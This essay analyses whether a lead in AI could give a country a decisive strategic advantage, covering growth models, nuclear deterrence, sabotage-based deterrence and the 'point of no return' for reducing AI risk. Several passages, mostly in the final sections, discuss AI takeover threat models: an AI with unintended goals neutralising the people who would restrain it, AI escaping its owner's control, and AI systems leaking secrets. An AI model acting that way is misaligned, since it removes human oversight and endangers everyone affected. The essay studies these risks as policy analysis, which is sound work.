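Copying might not keep working during an intelligence explosion. Distillation requires access to the model, and a company could keep its best models to itself. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects leaks and spying to decline sharply once AI does the research, because no human would know the important secrets, there would be no human staff for a spy to join, and superhuman AI could defend the company's computers. The commenter concludes that a head start of years would definitely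 be enough for even a small nation to outgrow the rest of the world, and that a head start of months might be, as long as others didn't attack it or impose a very strong trade embargo.

This is the best reason to think that today's close competition could end suddenly, but it has two weaknesses. The reader assumes that a company could easily stop its AI systems from leaking secrets, which is doubtful while developers can't reliably control their behavior. The leader would also have to secure its models before the explosion began, since a rival that stole a model capable of automating AI research could start an explosion of its own. A rival with fewer chips would still be at a disadvantage, because with a tenth of the leader's computing power it could run only about a tenth as many copies.

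Aschenbrenner's claim and the argument that rivals would follow closely therefore rest on different assumptions about secrecy as well as speed. A lead of months could be decisive if AI improves very quickly inside an organization that rivals can't infiltrate. If rivals can infiltrate it, or stop its work by sabotage, the leader may never be more than a few weeks ahead.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

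In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson considers whether the leading country in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without aggression or breaking international norms. He calls the ideas speculative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

The lead in growth would have to last for years. A country that produces a quarter of the world's output, roughly the American share, has to triple in size relative to everyone else before it produces half. That takes about twelve years if its economy grows ten percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's, and a little over four if the difference is thirty points. One participant in a discussion with Kokotajlo proposed half of world output as an upper limit on the advantage an AI would need,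 reasoning that an AI with that much could probably win by brute military force. It might need far less if it had better weapons or was very good at persuasion.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how a country could turn a temporary advantage into a permanent one. It could buy up critical minerals and good sites for power plants before others understood their value, or build enormous solar farms on the high seas or in space, where no state has clear authority to remove them. The country would keep these resources even after everyone else had equally good AI.

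The country with the best AI might not grow the fastest. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI and robots to make very rapid industrial growth possible. An authoritarian state that reinvests more of its output and ignores environmental rules might expand its industry faster than a democracy with better models. That could shift power toward the authoritarian state, perhaps decisively.

### RAND's economic model

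*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study published in February, examines when an early lead closes and when it grows. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback keeps widening, so that the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance within a relevant time. The definition doesn't require that the leader be able to coerce anyone.

The model has two economies, each of which could be a country or a bloc. AI can replace human labor completely in both. Sytsma tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their technology (*x*), how widely they deploy AI (*z*), the hardware they have to run it (*h*), and income per person (*y*). Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means equality, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

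With *a*, *b* and *c* standing for the effect that each gap has on its own growth, the equations are:

*dx/dt* = φ + *ax* + β × min(*z*, *h*)

*dz/dt* = ξ + *bz* + ρ*x* − τ × max(0, *z* − *h*)

*dh/dt* = ψ + *ch* + μ*y*

The terms φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's head starts in technology, deployment and hardware. They last for a fixed period and then fade. After that, a negative *a* means knowledge spreads and the technology gap tends to close. At *a* = −0.14, for example, the gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. A positive *a* means better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion.

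The other terms connect the gaps. Deployment improves technology, because developers learn from using AI at scale (β), and better technology encourages more deployment (ρ). A shortage of hardware holds deployment back, and τ measures how strongly. Higher income pays for more hardware (μ). Income depends on capital as well as technology and deployment. Sytsma runs the model with investment that responds quickly to higher productivity, and again with investment that responds slowly.

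An early lead can become permanent in three ways:

- **Intelligence explosion.** When *a* is positive, the technology gap feeds itself.
- **Deployment flywheel.** When hardware is plentiful, deployment and technology can reinforce each other faster than the gaps close. The condition is βρ > *ab*.
- **Hardware reinvestment.** When hardware is scarce, the leader can use its higher income to buy more of it, deploy more AI and improve its technology further. With fast investment, the condition is βμ > *a*(*c* + μ).

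The flywheel condition is easier to meet than it may look, and it can be met without recursive self-improvement. If *a* and *b* are both −0.2, their product is 0.04, and each gap would halve in about three and a half years by itself. With β and ρ both at 0.3, βρ is 0.09, which exceeds 0.04, so the gap between the economies grows. With both at 0.1, βρ is only 0.01 and the gap closes.

Sytsma ran 4,000 twenty-year simulations, drawing most values at random from wide ranges. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The table shows how often the economies were on course to converge and how often the leader's income per person reached a hundred times the follower's.

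| Head start | Converging, fast investment | Converging, slow investment | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made an extreme gap more likely but had almost no effect on whether the economies converged. Under the model's equations, once the head start fades, the feedback coefficients determine whether a gap grows or shrinks, and the gap's size affects only how long it takes to become large. Any lead will therefore grow if the feedback is strong enough, so the model has no minimum lead, but even a very large lead will disappear if the feedback is too weak.

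The model's result would change if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, as they might if a larger gap gave them more to copy. Sytsma notes that in some runs where the gap grows without limit, it would then settle at a very large but finite size.

The table's figure of roughly 80% comes mostly from the range of values chosen for *a*, so it is neither the probability of a decisive economic advantage nor evidence that those values are likely. Sytsma draws *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the runs assume an intelligence explosion, and all of those diverge given the study's other ranges. Somewhat fewer than half of the remaining runs diverge. The upper limit of 0.50 rests on rough assumptions: that automating AI research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the gain stays with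 the leader.

The size of the gap also varies. In the runs that diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap, which were more than a quarter of the total, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after twenty years. It is hard to call that advantage *decisive*, even if the gap was still growing. A hundredfold gap fits the term better. If the leader spent a tenth of its income on hardware, an equally populous follower would need ten years of its entire output to match one year of that spending. To open a gap that large, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for two decades.

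Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion. Hardware reinvestment accounted for another 80. The deployment flywheel accounted for only 2, mainly because a shortage of hardware soon limited the growth of deployment. Runs with an intelligence explosion took about ten years on average to reach the hundredfold gap, and the others generally took longer.

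Sytsma also tested whether a follower could change the outcome by acting when the leader was five times richer. A medium-strength package of restrictions on chips, supply chains and AI development prevented a hundredfold gap in 67.5% of the cases without an intelligence explosion but in only 6.2% of those with one. The first figure comes from fewer than a hundred runs. The second is low partly because the intervention lowered *a* by 0.04, too little to reverse a strongly positive value. Acting earlier generally worked better, and Sytsma concludes that a follower that waits for proof that the gap is permanent may act too late.

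### From a lead in AI to power

A hundredfold advantage in income would surely bring some kind of power, but the model leaves out war, alliances and AI that escapes its owner's control. A smaller lead in AI may bring much less. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, identify at least five races between the United States and China. A country could win the race to develop the most advanced AI and still lose the others, which include integrating AI into the economy and national security organizations, and shaping the technology that the rest of the world uses.

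*Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, breaks the path to victory into stages. A country has to develop better AI, deploy it, gain a specific competitive advantage from it, and have a plan for turning that advantage into the result it wants while an adversary tries to prevent it. The country can fail at any stage. Using examples from chess, finance, cybersecurity and other fields, CSET finds that better AI may be decisive in one application and negligible or even counterproductive in another. It expects some decisive advantages but not many, partly because the lead in AI may be "too small and fleeting."

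CSET considers six kinds of plan. One is dominance, in which a stronger competitor imposes its will on a weaker one. Another is denial, which means preventing adversaries from reaching their own goals, and a country might achieve that with a much smaller lead. This matters for the frontrunner argument because a project's lead can be large enough for denial but too small for dominance.

Ding and Dafoe, whose work *Against racing to AGI* cites, studied earlier general-purpose technologies (those with uses across the whole economy). They think it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and a better design is of limited use until factories can produce it. Progress in robotics has been comparatively slow, so a leader in AI might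 need years to build what its AI had designed in weeks, which could give its rivals time to catch up.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington defense think tank CNAS, reaches a similar conclusion even though it assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists. AGI adds to a country's power only once it performs particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and turning it into power may sometimes prove unworkable. CNAS lists five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects at home and abroad. Several of these could weaken the country that gets AGI first, and losing control of its AI would be a disaster for it.

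CNAS also recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China develops it first. A rival that had prepared this way would expect to catch up, so the leader would have to use its advantage before the rival copied its system. The leader might not know how long it had, or even that it was ahead, because AGI may not arrive at a distinct moment that either country can observe.

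## Whether nuclear deterrence rules out a decisive advantage

A country could use a lead in AI to gain enormous wealth and the world's best conventional forces and still be unable to dominate a rival that can destroy its cities. Nuclear deterrence is the hardest test for any claim of world domination because even a small arsenal could do more damage than most leaders would accept. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense would have to hold against all of them.

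### How a second strike limits power

A country has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recounts that the United States tried to preserve its large nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union in the 1940s and 1950s, and that states sought secure second-strike capabilities as the gap narrowed. From the early 1960s, policy rested on mutual assured destruction, the view that neither side could win a nuclear war and so neither should start one.

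In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon compares conventional conflicts to wrestling matches, where size and strength count most. He compares intense conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the issue can outbid a much stronger opponent.

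North Korea is the clearest example. Sam Winter-Levy said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea but very limited ability to coerce it on matters it cares about. This suggests that the hundredfold income gap in Sytsma's model might not let a leader dictate terms to a nuclear-armed follower.

Deterrence is much weaker on lesser matters. A threat of nuclear war is believable when a government is about to fall, but not in a dispute over tariffs. Fearon accepts that the first country to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize marginal territory even from a nuclear power. Most countries also have neither nuclear weapons nor an ally that would use them for their defense. The leader in AI could therefore gain control over much of the world and still lack a decisive strategic advantage as Bostrom defines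 it.

### What would have to be true

In broad terms, a leader could escape retaliation by disabling a rival's weapons, by disrupting the rival's ability to order their use, or by intercepting whatever the rival launched. It would probably need to combine these. Suppose the rival has *N* weapons, the leader prevents the launch of a fraction *f*, and it intercepts a fraction *d* of the rest. The number that get through is

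*N* × (1 − *f*) × (1 − *d*)

If the rival has 300 weapons, preventing 95% of launches leaves 15. Intercepting two-thirds of those leaves five, which could still destroy several cities.

A claim of 95% effectiveness could also mean a 95% chance that everything works and a 5% chance of a disaster. The difference matters because weapons can survive in large groups. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so the average outcome is a poor guide to the worst plausible one.

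For a decisive advantage over nuclear-armed rivals, all of these conditions would have to hold at once:

- The leader can prevent or intercept almost all retaliation.
- It can be confident of this beforehand, without ever testing the whole plan.
- Its rivals don't restore their deterrents while it prepares.
- The target's allies can't retaliate, or choose not to.
- The leader's government accepts the remaining risk and the deaths it would cause.
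- Military success gives the leader political control.

If each condition had an 80% chance of holding and they were independent, all six would hold about 26% of the time. They are not really independent, since a big enough lead in AI would help with several of them. It would help least with the last one. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* cites Vietnam and Afghanistan as cases where the United States had unchallenged technological superiority and still lost.

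A leader might not have to attack. A rival convinced that it could no longer retaliate might give in, and the fifth condition would then matter less. But the rival would have to be as confident in the leader's untested plan as the leader was.

### The skeptical case

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect a leader's rivals to adapt. Every improvement in finding or stopping nuclear weapons gives them a reason to hide their weapons better, build more or add decoys, and many of these measures are cheap and need no advanced AI. An attacker needs to be nearly certain of success, so a defender only has to create enough doubt. Some governments have also prepared for the loss of their leadership. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions for that case, and the Soviet Union built a system to retaliate automatically.

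Fearon objects to arguments that credit superintelligence with any power that physics allows, because they leave no defense or policy worth discussing. Fearon therefore looks for things that even a superintelligence couldn't do. It couldn't predict which plan a general would choose by flipping a coin in private, because it wouldn't have the necessary information. It also couldn't reliably forecast a unique event that depended on thousands of uncertain steps. Simulations would help, but they would rest on assumptions about the rival that nobody could check without starting the war.

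Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist for a stronger claim, that parts of the problem are intractable for any computer. Winter-Levy isn't sure about going that far. The skeptical case holds without Geist's claim, because a government can refuse to gamble even on a plan that may well be feasible. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a report that an AI had located every Chinese weapon with complete certainty, and whether that belief would be enough to act on.

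Integrating a new weapon would also take time because, besides building factories for it, people would have to settle disputes between departments, rewrite military doctrine and train the forces that use it. Fearon thinks AI's most important military effect may be on which countries can make their arms industries far more efficient, and that this depends more on a country's government and society than on its AI.

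The argument that a 95% effective strike is useless involves a political judgment as well as a technical one. Most academic specialists hold that once a rival can destroy even a few cities, the balance of surviving forces hardly matters. American policy has long followed a different approach, known as damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. A government that thought this way might take risks that are irrational under the academic theory, particularly if it was already at war or expected to be attacked. Still, accepting the loss of five cities during a war is very different from choosing to lose them in peacetime to gain dominance.

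The skeptical case is weakest on speed. Winter-Levy says that the outcome depends on whether AI produces military advantages faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, even for a year or two, this could open a window of vulnerability. Something similar happened during the Cold War, when the Soviet Union was slow to adapt to American submarine tracking between the 1960s and the 1980s. Winter-Levy thinks the advantage was never large enough for a disarming strike, but Pimpale notes that many people in the United States in the 1980s believed the country was close to being able to carry one out. AI could make such a window harder to notice, because rivals can see new satellites and missile defenses but may not know that another state has become much better at analyzing data it already collects.

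A government that fears losing its deterrent may adapt by building more weapons or letting lower-ranking officers launch them. Both steps make retaliation more certain, but they also make an accident more likely.

### The case that deterrence could erode by the mid-2030s

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that deterrence has lasted because escaping it, though possible, was too expensive. AI could change this by automating the engineering, testing and paperwork that make military equipment costly. Pimpale expects costs to fall tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would let a country with a large AI lead attempt several huge projects at once while its rivals struggled to keep up.

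The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel out a dollar of the other side's spending. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender would lose a spending race. If the interceptor cost $100,000, defense would be cheaper than attack. But that would require a hundredfold reduction in its price, ten times the forecast reduction. The table shows the ratio under different assumptions. Its first and third rows use Pimpale's prices, and the other two are illustrations.

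| Assumption | Leader's interceptor | Rival's missile | Leader's cost per rival dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prices | $10 million | $1 million | $10 |
| Leader's costs fall tenfold | $1 million | $1 million | $1 |
| Leader's costs fall a hundredfold | $100,000 | $1 million | $0.10 |
| Leader's costs fall tenfold, rival's fivefold | $1 million | $200,000 | $5 |

A tenfold saving only makes the two sides' costs equal. That could be enough for a leader with a much larger economy, but decoys would again favor the rival, because they cost less than missiles and can use up just as many interceptors.

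Even a tenfold saving is hard to derive from Pimpale's evidence, which is drawn from the accounts of two American rocket companies. Research and development makes up 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21% or 22%. The remaining 31% to 51% goes to making and launching the product. If AI made all the research and administration free and changed nothing else, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. To reach ten, AI would also have to remove roughly 70% to 80% of the remaining cost, which includes materials and the wages of welders and technicians.

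Pimpale's partial answer is that much of a component's price comes from earlier research and testing. For example, one device that satellites use to work out their orientation can sell for more than $100,000, although its parts cost a few thousand dollars. Military products also carry heavy costs for documentation and security clearances. Savings on these costs could be large, but savings on research would matter less in mass production. A country that builds tens of thousands of interceptors spreads the research cost over all of them, so materials and factory work make up more of the price of each one.

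The assumption about AI seems more likely to hold. In a longer essay, Pimpale assumes that by 2032 to 2038 AI can do most computer programming and almost all low-expertise office work, but is not necessarily superintelligent. AI already completes many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so this part of the forecast may come true early, though factories may not keep pace.

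The assumption about rivals is more doubtful. The cost-exchange ratio turns sharply in the leader's favor only if the rival's costs stay about the same, yet Pimpale imagines both the United States and China using AI throughout their defense industries. A rival with somewhat worse AI would still save a great deal (see the last row of the table). It would also have time to respond, since Pimpale estimates that a leader would need two to five years to break out after gaining a sufficient lead. Pimpale also concedes that preserving the ability to retaliate "tends to be much easier" than defending against retaliation.

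Pimpale replies that the leader could answer each countermeasure faster than the rival could devise the next. The leader might also hide the purpose of what it was building. For this to work, the leader would have to stay far ahead in both design and production for several years, without leaks and without provoking the rival into a large enough response. Deterrence therefore doesn't rule out a decisive strategic advantage, but a lead of a few months probably wouldn't overcome it. The main exception would be a takeoff so fast that AI also transformed manufacturing within those months.

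### Acting on an expected advantage

Rivals have to decide what to do long before they know whether nuclear deterrence rules out a decisive advantage. A RAND report quoted by Government Executive (2018) found that a system for tracking nuclear launchers "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing," and that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than a working one. One likely reason is that a rival who sees an unfinished system can still respond to it.

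A preventive war is one that a state starts because fighting now looks better than fighting later. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller writes that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than how fast the technology is advancing. A state that expected permanent subjugation might attack despite poor odds, as Japan did in 1941. Mueller writes that China might instead prefer to leave American companies alone while they do the expensive pioneering work, then steal or copy the results and put them to use faster.

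Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make states "quick on the trigger" in a crisis. AI makes such fears hard to settle, because inspectors can't count AI capabilities as they can missiles, and a state may not know whether someone has already broken into its military networks. Two governments could therefore enter a confrontation each believing it was likely to win. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence, namely war, losing the race and losing control of the AI. They don't think China is yet bent on racing, and they warn the United States against provoking it to start.

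### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, it endangers its rivals whether or not it manages to control the AI. The rivals will therefore sabotage the project, by secretly degrading the training of its models or, at the extreme, by physically attacking its data centers. Since every state can expect this response, none should try for a monopoly.

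Michael Mazarr of RAND sets out the main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI facilities in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat of a decisive attack isn't credible. Intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be good enough to justify a war, and governments would have no obvious threshold for when to act. A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals noticed could also block the attack meant to stop it. Mazarr fears that each side would grow increasingly paranoid about the other and be ready to strike on ambiguous evidence.

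Mazarr also thinks the nuclear comparison behind MAIM is backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because a first strike couldn't succeed, whereas MAIM depends on first strikes succeeding. This is a serious problem for the more violent forms of MAIM, but less so for covert sabotage, which might delay a project without starting a war. But a state that expects its sabotage to stay secret has little reason to fear retaliation, and its victim may blame the wrong country.

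A reply in AI Frontiers rejects the charge that threats of sabotage are aggressive. On this view, a state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and a rival threatening its project is defending itself and the balance of power. That may be fair ethically, but the rival can't use it to determine when a commercial AI project has become a bid for dominance.

Sabotage might occur whether or not anyone adopts it as a doctrine. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the competition between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons" or the option of a preemptive strike makes matters worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model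 includes dangers that threaten both countries, such as the misuse or spread of AI. These results follow from the payoffs Root assigns, so they show how rational governments could come into conflict but don't indicate how likely that is.

### Restraint and resilience

The leader could instead try to convince its rivals that it wouldn't use an advantage against them. Patell and Guest use the word "trampling" for an attempt to threaten another country's survival. A government can tie its own hands by publicly promising not to trample anyone, if the promise would be costly to break. The promise reassures a rival only if

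cost of breaking it > gain from trampling

A decisive strategic advantage could make the gain from breaking a promise enormous. It could also make the consequences less severe, because countries usually punish broken promises in later dealings and the victims might be unable to. An aggressive government could therefore make the same promise as a peaceful one and break it once it had the advantage.

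The problem is easier when rivals are uncertain, as they almost certainly will be. A rival might doubt that AI can produce a decisive advantage, that the United States will get one, and that the United States would then use it to dominate others. Suppose the rival puts these probabilities at 50%, 50% and 40%. The combined risk is 10%, the point at which war became the better choice in the earlier example, where domination was ten times as bad as fighting. American promises could prevent a war without being fully convincing. If they reduced the last probability from 40% to 20%, the combined risk would fall to 5% and the rival would do better to wait.

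*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, April 2026) proposes a strategy that relies less on trust. The United States would make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand attacks and develop ways to counter the military capabilities that rivals gain from AI, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. A rival would then have less to gain from attacking, and the United States would have less reason to panic if someone else reached AGI first.

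This approach works even if rivals don't believe anything the United States tells them, but it requires investment in advance. In the 2025 volume, Mueller notes that an AI industry has many weak points, that an attacker can choose whichever remains unprotected, and that heavy security may slow research. Resilience is also hard to combine with MAIM. Sabotage can deter a bid for monopoly only if AI projects remain vulnerable, and the rideout strategy would make American projects less vulnerable. A rival counting on sabotage as its last resort might therefore act before the new protection was finished. Pairing resilience with promises of restraint, as Mazarr recommends, would reduce that risk but not remove it.

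### A response that can come before the endpoint

Rivals may respond to the prospect of a decisive strategic advantage years before anyone has one, even if the leader's plan for gaining it would not work. Pimpale expects major powers that lose faith in their deterrents to enlarge their arsenals, shorten the time they allow for decisions and target each other's AI and chip industries before the leader completes its projects. LawAI, a legal research organization, also expects countries to adopt high-risk strategies to keep their ability to threaten a nuclear strike.

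Someone who dates the end of a takeoff by the arrival of a decisive strategic advantage could therefore miss its most dangerous period. The advantage might also never arrive, because war or sabotage could destroy the lead that rivals feared. For a government trying to avoid a war, the more urgent date is when its rivals start to believe they are running out of time. That depends on what they can see of its AI and what they think the government intends.

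## The point of no return

Like governments, people who want to make AI safer may have to act before anyone can dominate the world. They could run out of time years before an AI takes control of anything. Daniel Kokotajlo calls the time when they run out the point of no return.

Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* introduces the idea through career planning. Kokotajlo argues that a plan has to produce results while people can still change what happens, and that this period may end long before the takeover. A plan that produces results in nine years may therefore be too late even if the takeover is ten years away. Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who makes a similar point about climate change, where the effects arrive long after the last chance to prevent them.

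*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) defines the point of no return as "the day we lose most of our ability to reduce AI risk." It could be the day an AI with unintended goals finishes training or is deployed, or it could come years earlier if weaker systems have already sent events off course. Kokotajlo adds that it will probably be "an extended period where we gradually lose influence over the future" rather than a single day, and that period may already have begun.

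### An exact version

Turning this into an endpoint that has a date requires a quantity and a threshold. Let *R*(*t*) be the largest reduction in risk that any policy still available at time *t* could achieve. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 30% without further action and the best available policy would lower it to 10%, *R* is 20 percentage points. The point of no return is then the earliest time *t*\* after which *R* stays below a chosen fraction *k* of its starting value:

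*R*(*t*) < *k* × *R*(0) for all *t* ≥ *t*\*

The numbers in this example are invented. The risk without further action stays at 30% throughout, and *R* doesn't recover after year 4.

| Year | *R*, in percentage points | Share of the original *R* left | Lowest risk still achievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100% | 10% |
| 1 | 18 | 90% | 12% |
| 2 | 12 | 60% | 18% |
| 3 | 7 | 35% | 23% |
| 4 | 3 | 15% | 27% |

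People reach the point of no return in year 3 if losing "most" of the ability means losing half of it, and in year 4 if it means losing 80%. The largest drop comes in year 2, before either threshold, so anyone who waited until the point of no return to act would miss the year in which acting sooner would have helped most.

*R* has to stay below the threshold because some losses are temporary. A government that opposes all AI regulation might halve *R* for four years, and its successor might restore it. *R* can also rise, since researchers learn more about AI as it develops.

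The formula needs one more condition, because *R* can also fall when the risk itself falls. Suppose researchers find a way to make AI reliably safe and the risk drops from 30% to 1%. No policy could then lower it by more than one percentage point, so *R* would be tiny even though people were much safer. The definition therefore has to require that a substantial risk remains.

### Who "we" are and what is available

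In Kokotajlo's first essay, "we" means the people who work on reducing AI risk. That group could lose its influence while others keep theirs. Suppose a research institute can lower the risk by two percentage points today but can do almost nothing next year, when the leading company stops sharing its models. The institute will then have passed its point of no return, while governments may still be able to lower the risk by 20 percentage points.

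Kokotajlo's historical example also depends on who "we" are. By 1700, before growth in the world economy sped up, European empires ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. Kokotajlo thinks it was fairly clear by then whose culture and values would spread, and that other peoples could do much less about it than in 1000 or 1500. Most of the colonies later won their independence, but the spread of European languages, laws and settlers mostly proved irreversible. So whether even the same people had passed a point of no return depends on which loss one means. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy, and he later said he takes seriously an objection from Paul Christiano.

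*R* depends just as much on which policies count as "available". People could physically switch off every AI data center tomorrow, and if that counts, *R* will stay high until something can stop them by force. If we count only policies that today's governments would accept, *R* may already be low. A reasonable middle course is to count any policy that some identifiable group could carry out with a realistic amount of effort and luck.

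Policies also take time to put in place. If a treaty takes five years to negotiate and has to be in force by 2035, it is too late to start negotiating after 2030, even if AI is still harmless then.

### Takeover, extinction, value lock-in and strategic advantage

Kokotajlo describes a takeover as AI being firmly in political control of the world, giving people orders and monopolizing violence. Extinction is the death of every human. Value lock-in means that one set of values determines how society develops and nobody can change it afterward. Each of these, like a decisive strategic advantage, can happen without a point of no return, which can also happen without any of them.

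| Event | A case in which it happens alone |
|---|---|
| Point of no return | A company keeps a superhuman AI locked in its laboratory. Nobody knows how to give it safe goals, and rivals will release their own before anyone can persuade them to stop. |
| Takeover | Competing AI systems jointly run every government, but they depend on power plants whose human staff could still shut them down. |
| Extinction | An asteroid kills everyone before anybody builds dangerous AI. |
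| Value lock-in | Every country freely adopts the same constitution and has reliable AI enforce it forever, with no way to amend it. |
| Decisive strategic advantage | A state gains the means to dominate the world, never uses them, and continues to support work on AI safety. |

The first case comes from Kokotajlo. The second stretches the word "firmly," because rulers are not very secure if a strike could remove them. An irreversible takeover would always come at or after the point of no return. The asteroid case works only because of the condition that a substantial AI risk remains, which is not met if nobody is left to build AI. In the last case, the state's advantage might even increase *R*, because the state could halt dangerous projects that nobody else could stop.

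*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats AI takeover, the concentration of power and value lock-in as separate challenges. Lock-in could do great harm even if AI obeyed perfectly, because the people giving the orders might have bad or unfinished values. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of political changes since 1925 includes the spread of universal human rights, decolonization and the movement for animal rights. Locking in the prevailing values of 1925 would have prevented much of this.

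No regime has achieved lock-in so far, partly because every regime has needed people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even the worst historical systems left people with some influence, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Rulers also die, and their successors disagree with them. An AI that enforced a fixed set of values need not age or recruit followers, so it could preserve those values for far longer than any empire has lasted.

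### How people could lose the ability to act

Kokotajlo's essays describe several routes to the point of no return. In one, an AI with unintended goals neutralizes its opposition. It wouldn't need an army for this. If the people who would have restrained it no longer had any influence, its position would improve over time. Competition between several such systems might not prevent this, since the European empires fought one another throughout their conquests.

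In 2020 Kokotajlo could describe the opposition as a tiny group of researchers who wrote blog posts, but it has since grown. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, notes that a California law and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers now both deal with loss of control. Sidelining a few researchers would no longer be enough, although a law reduces the risk only if officials can enforce it.

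People could also cause the loss themselves, using AI that has no goals of its own. A company or government project that dismisses AI risk might use its latest models to win the public argument about it. This route seems easier to reverse than most of the others, because a serious accident or a change of leadership could reopen the debate.

A broader collapse of shared reasoning would be harder to repair. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, AI is good at little except persuasion, and the factions with the most money and data have the best persuasion tools. Politics becomes so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI developers to take the risk seriously. Even the people working on the problem may get worse at finding the truth. AI could also improve collective decision-making. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to build tools for this and get them into wide use before an intelligence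 explosion begins.

Financial interests could have the same result without any deception. In another of Kokotajlo's examples, companies have built fairly weak AI into much of the economy, and its abilities are improving faster than methods for making it safe. By then, so many people profit from AI that opposition to slowing down is too strong to overcome. A political movement or more safety research might have succeeded a few years earlier.

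Some opportunities close early for reasons that have little to do with opposition. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that aligned superintelligence, which reliably does what people want, could solve many problems later. But they think some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only before an intelligence explosion. Suppose three countries each have an equal chance of ending up in control of everything. States seldom stake everything on a fair bet, so all three have reason to sign an agreement that guarantees each a third. Once one of them knows it has won, signing would mean giving away two-thirds of what it would otherwise control.

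Slow institutions are another reason. If technology advances ten times faster while people think and meet at their usual speed, it is as if technology kept its normal pace but everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that a key American meeting on authorizing a COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator had to give at least 15 days' notice. During a tenfold acceleration, ten months' worth of ordinary progress would happen in a month's delay. AI advisers could help governments decide faster, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human brains and official schedules to remain a limit.

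### No second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a much more abrupt loss in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers won't be able to learn from a failed superintelligence as they do from a collapsed bridge. People can study and correct an AI's mistakes while it is too weak to kill everyone, but once it is strong enough, a mistake about its goals leaves nobody alive to correct it. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach to repair after launch.

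According to this argument, researchers can run any number of experiments on weaker systems, but those experiments take place under different conditions from the case that matters. A method that produces good behavior in an AI with no chance of taking over might fail in one that has a real chance, and nobody can check this safely beforehand.

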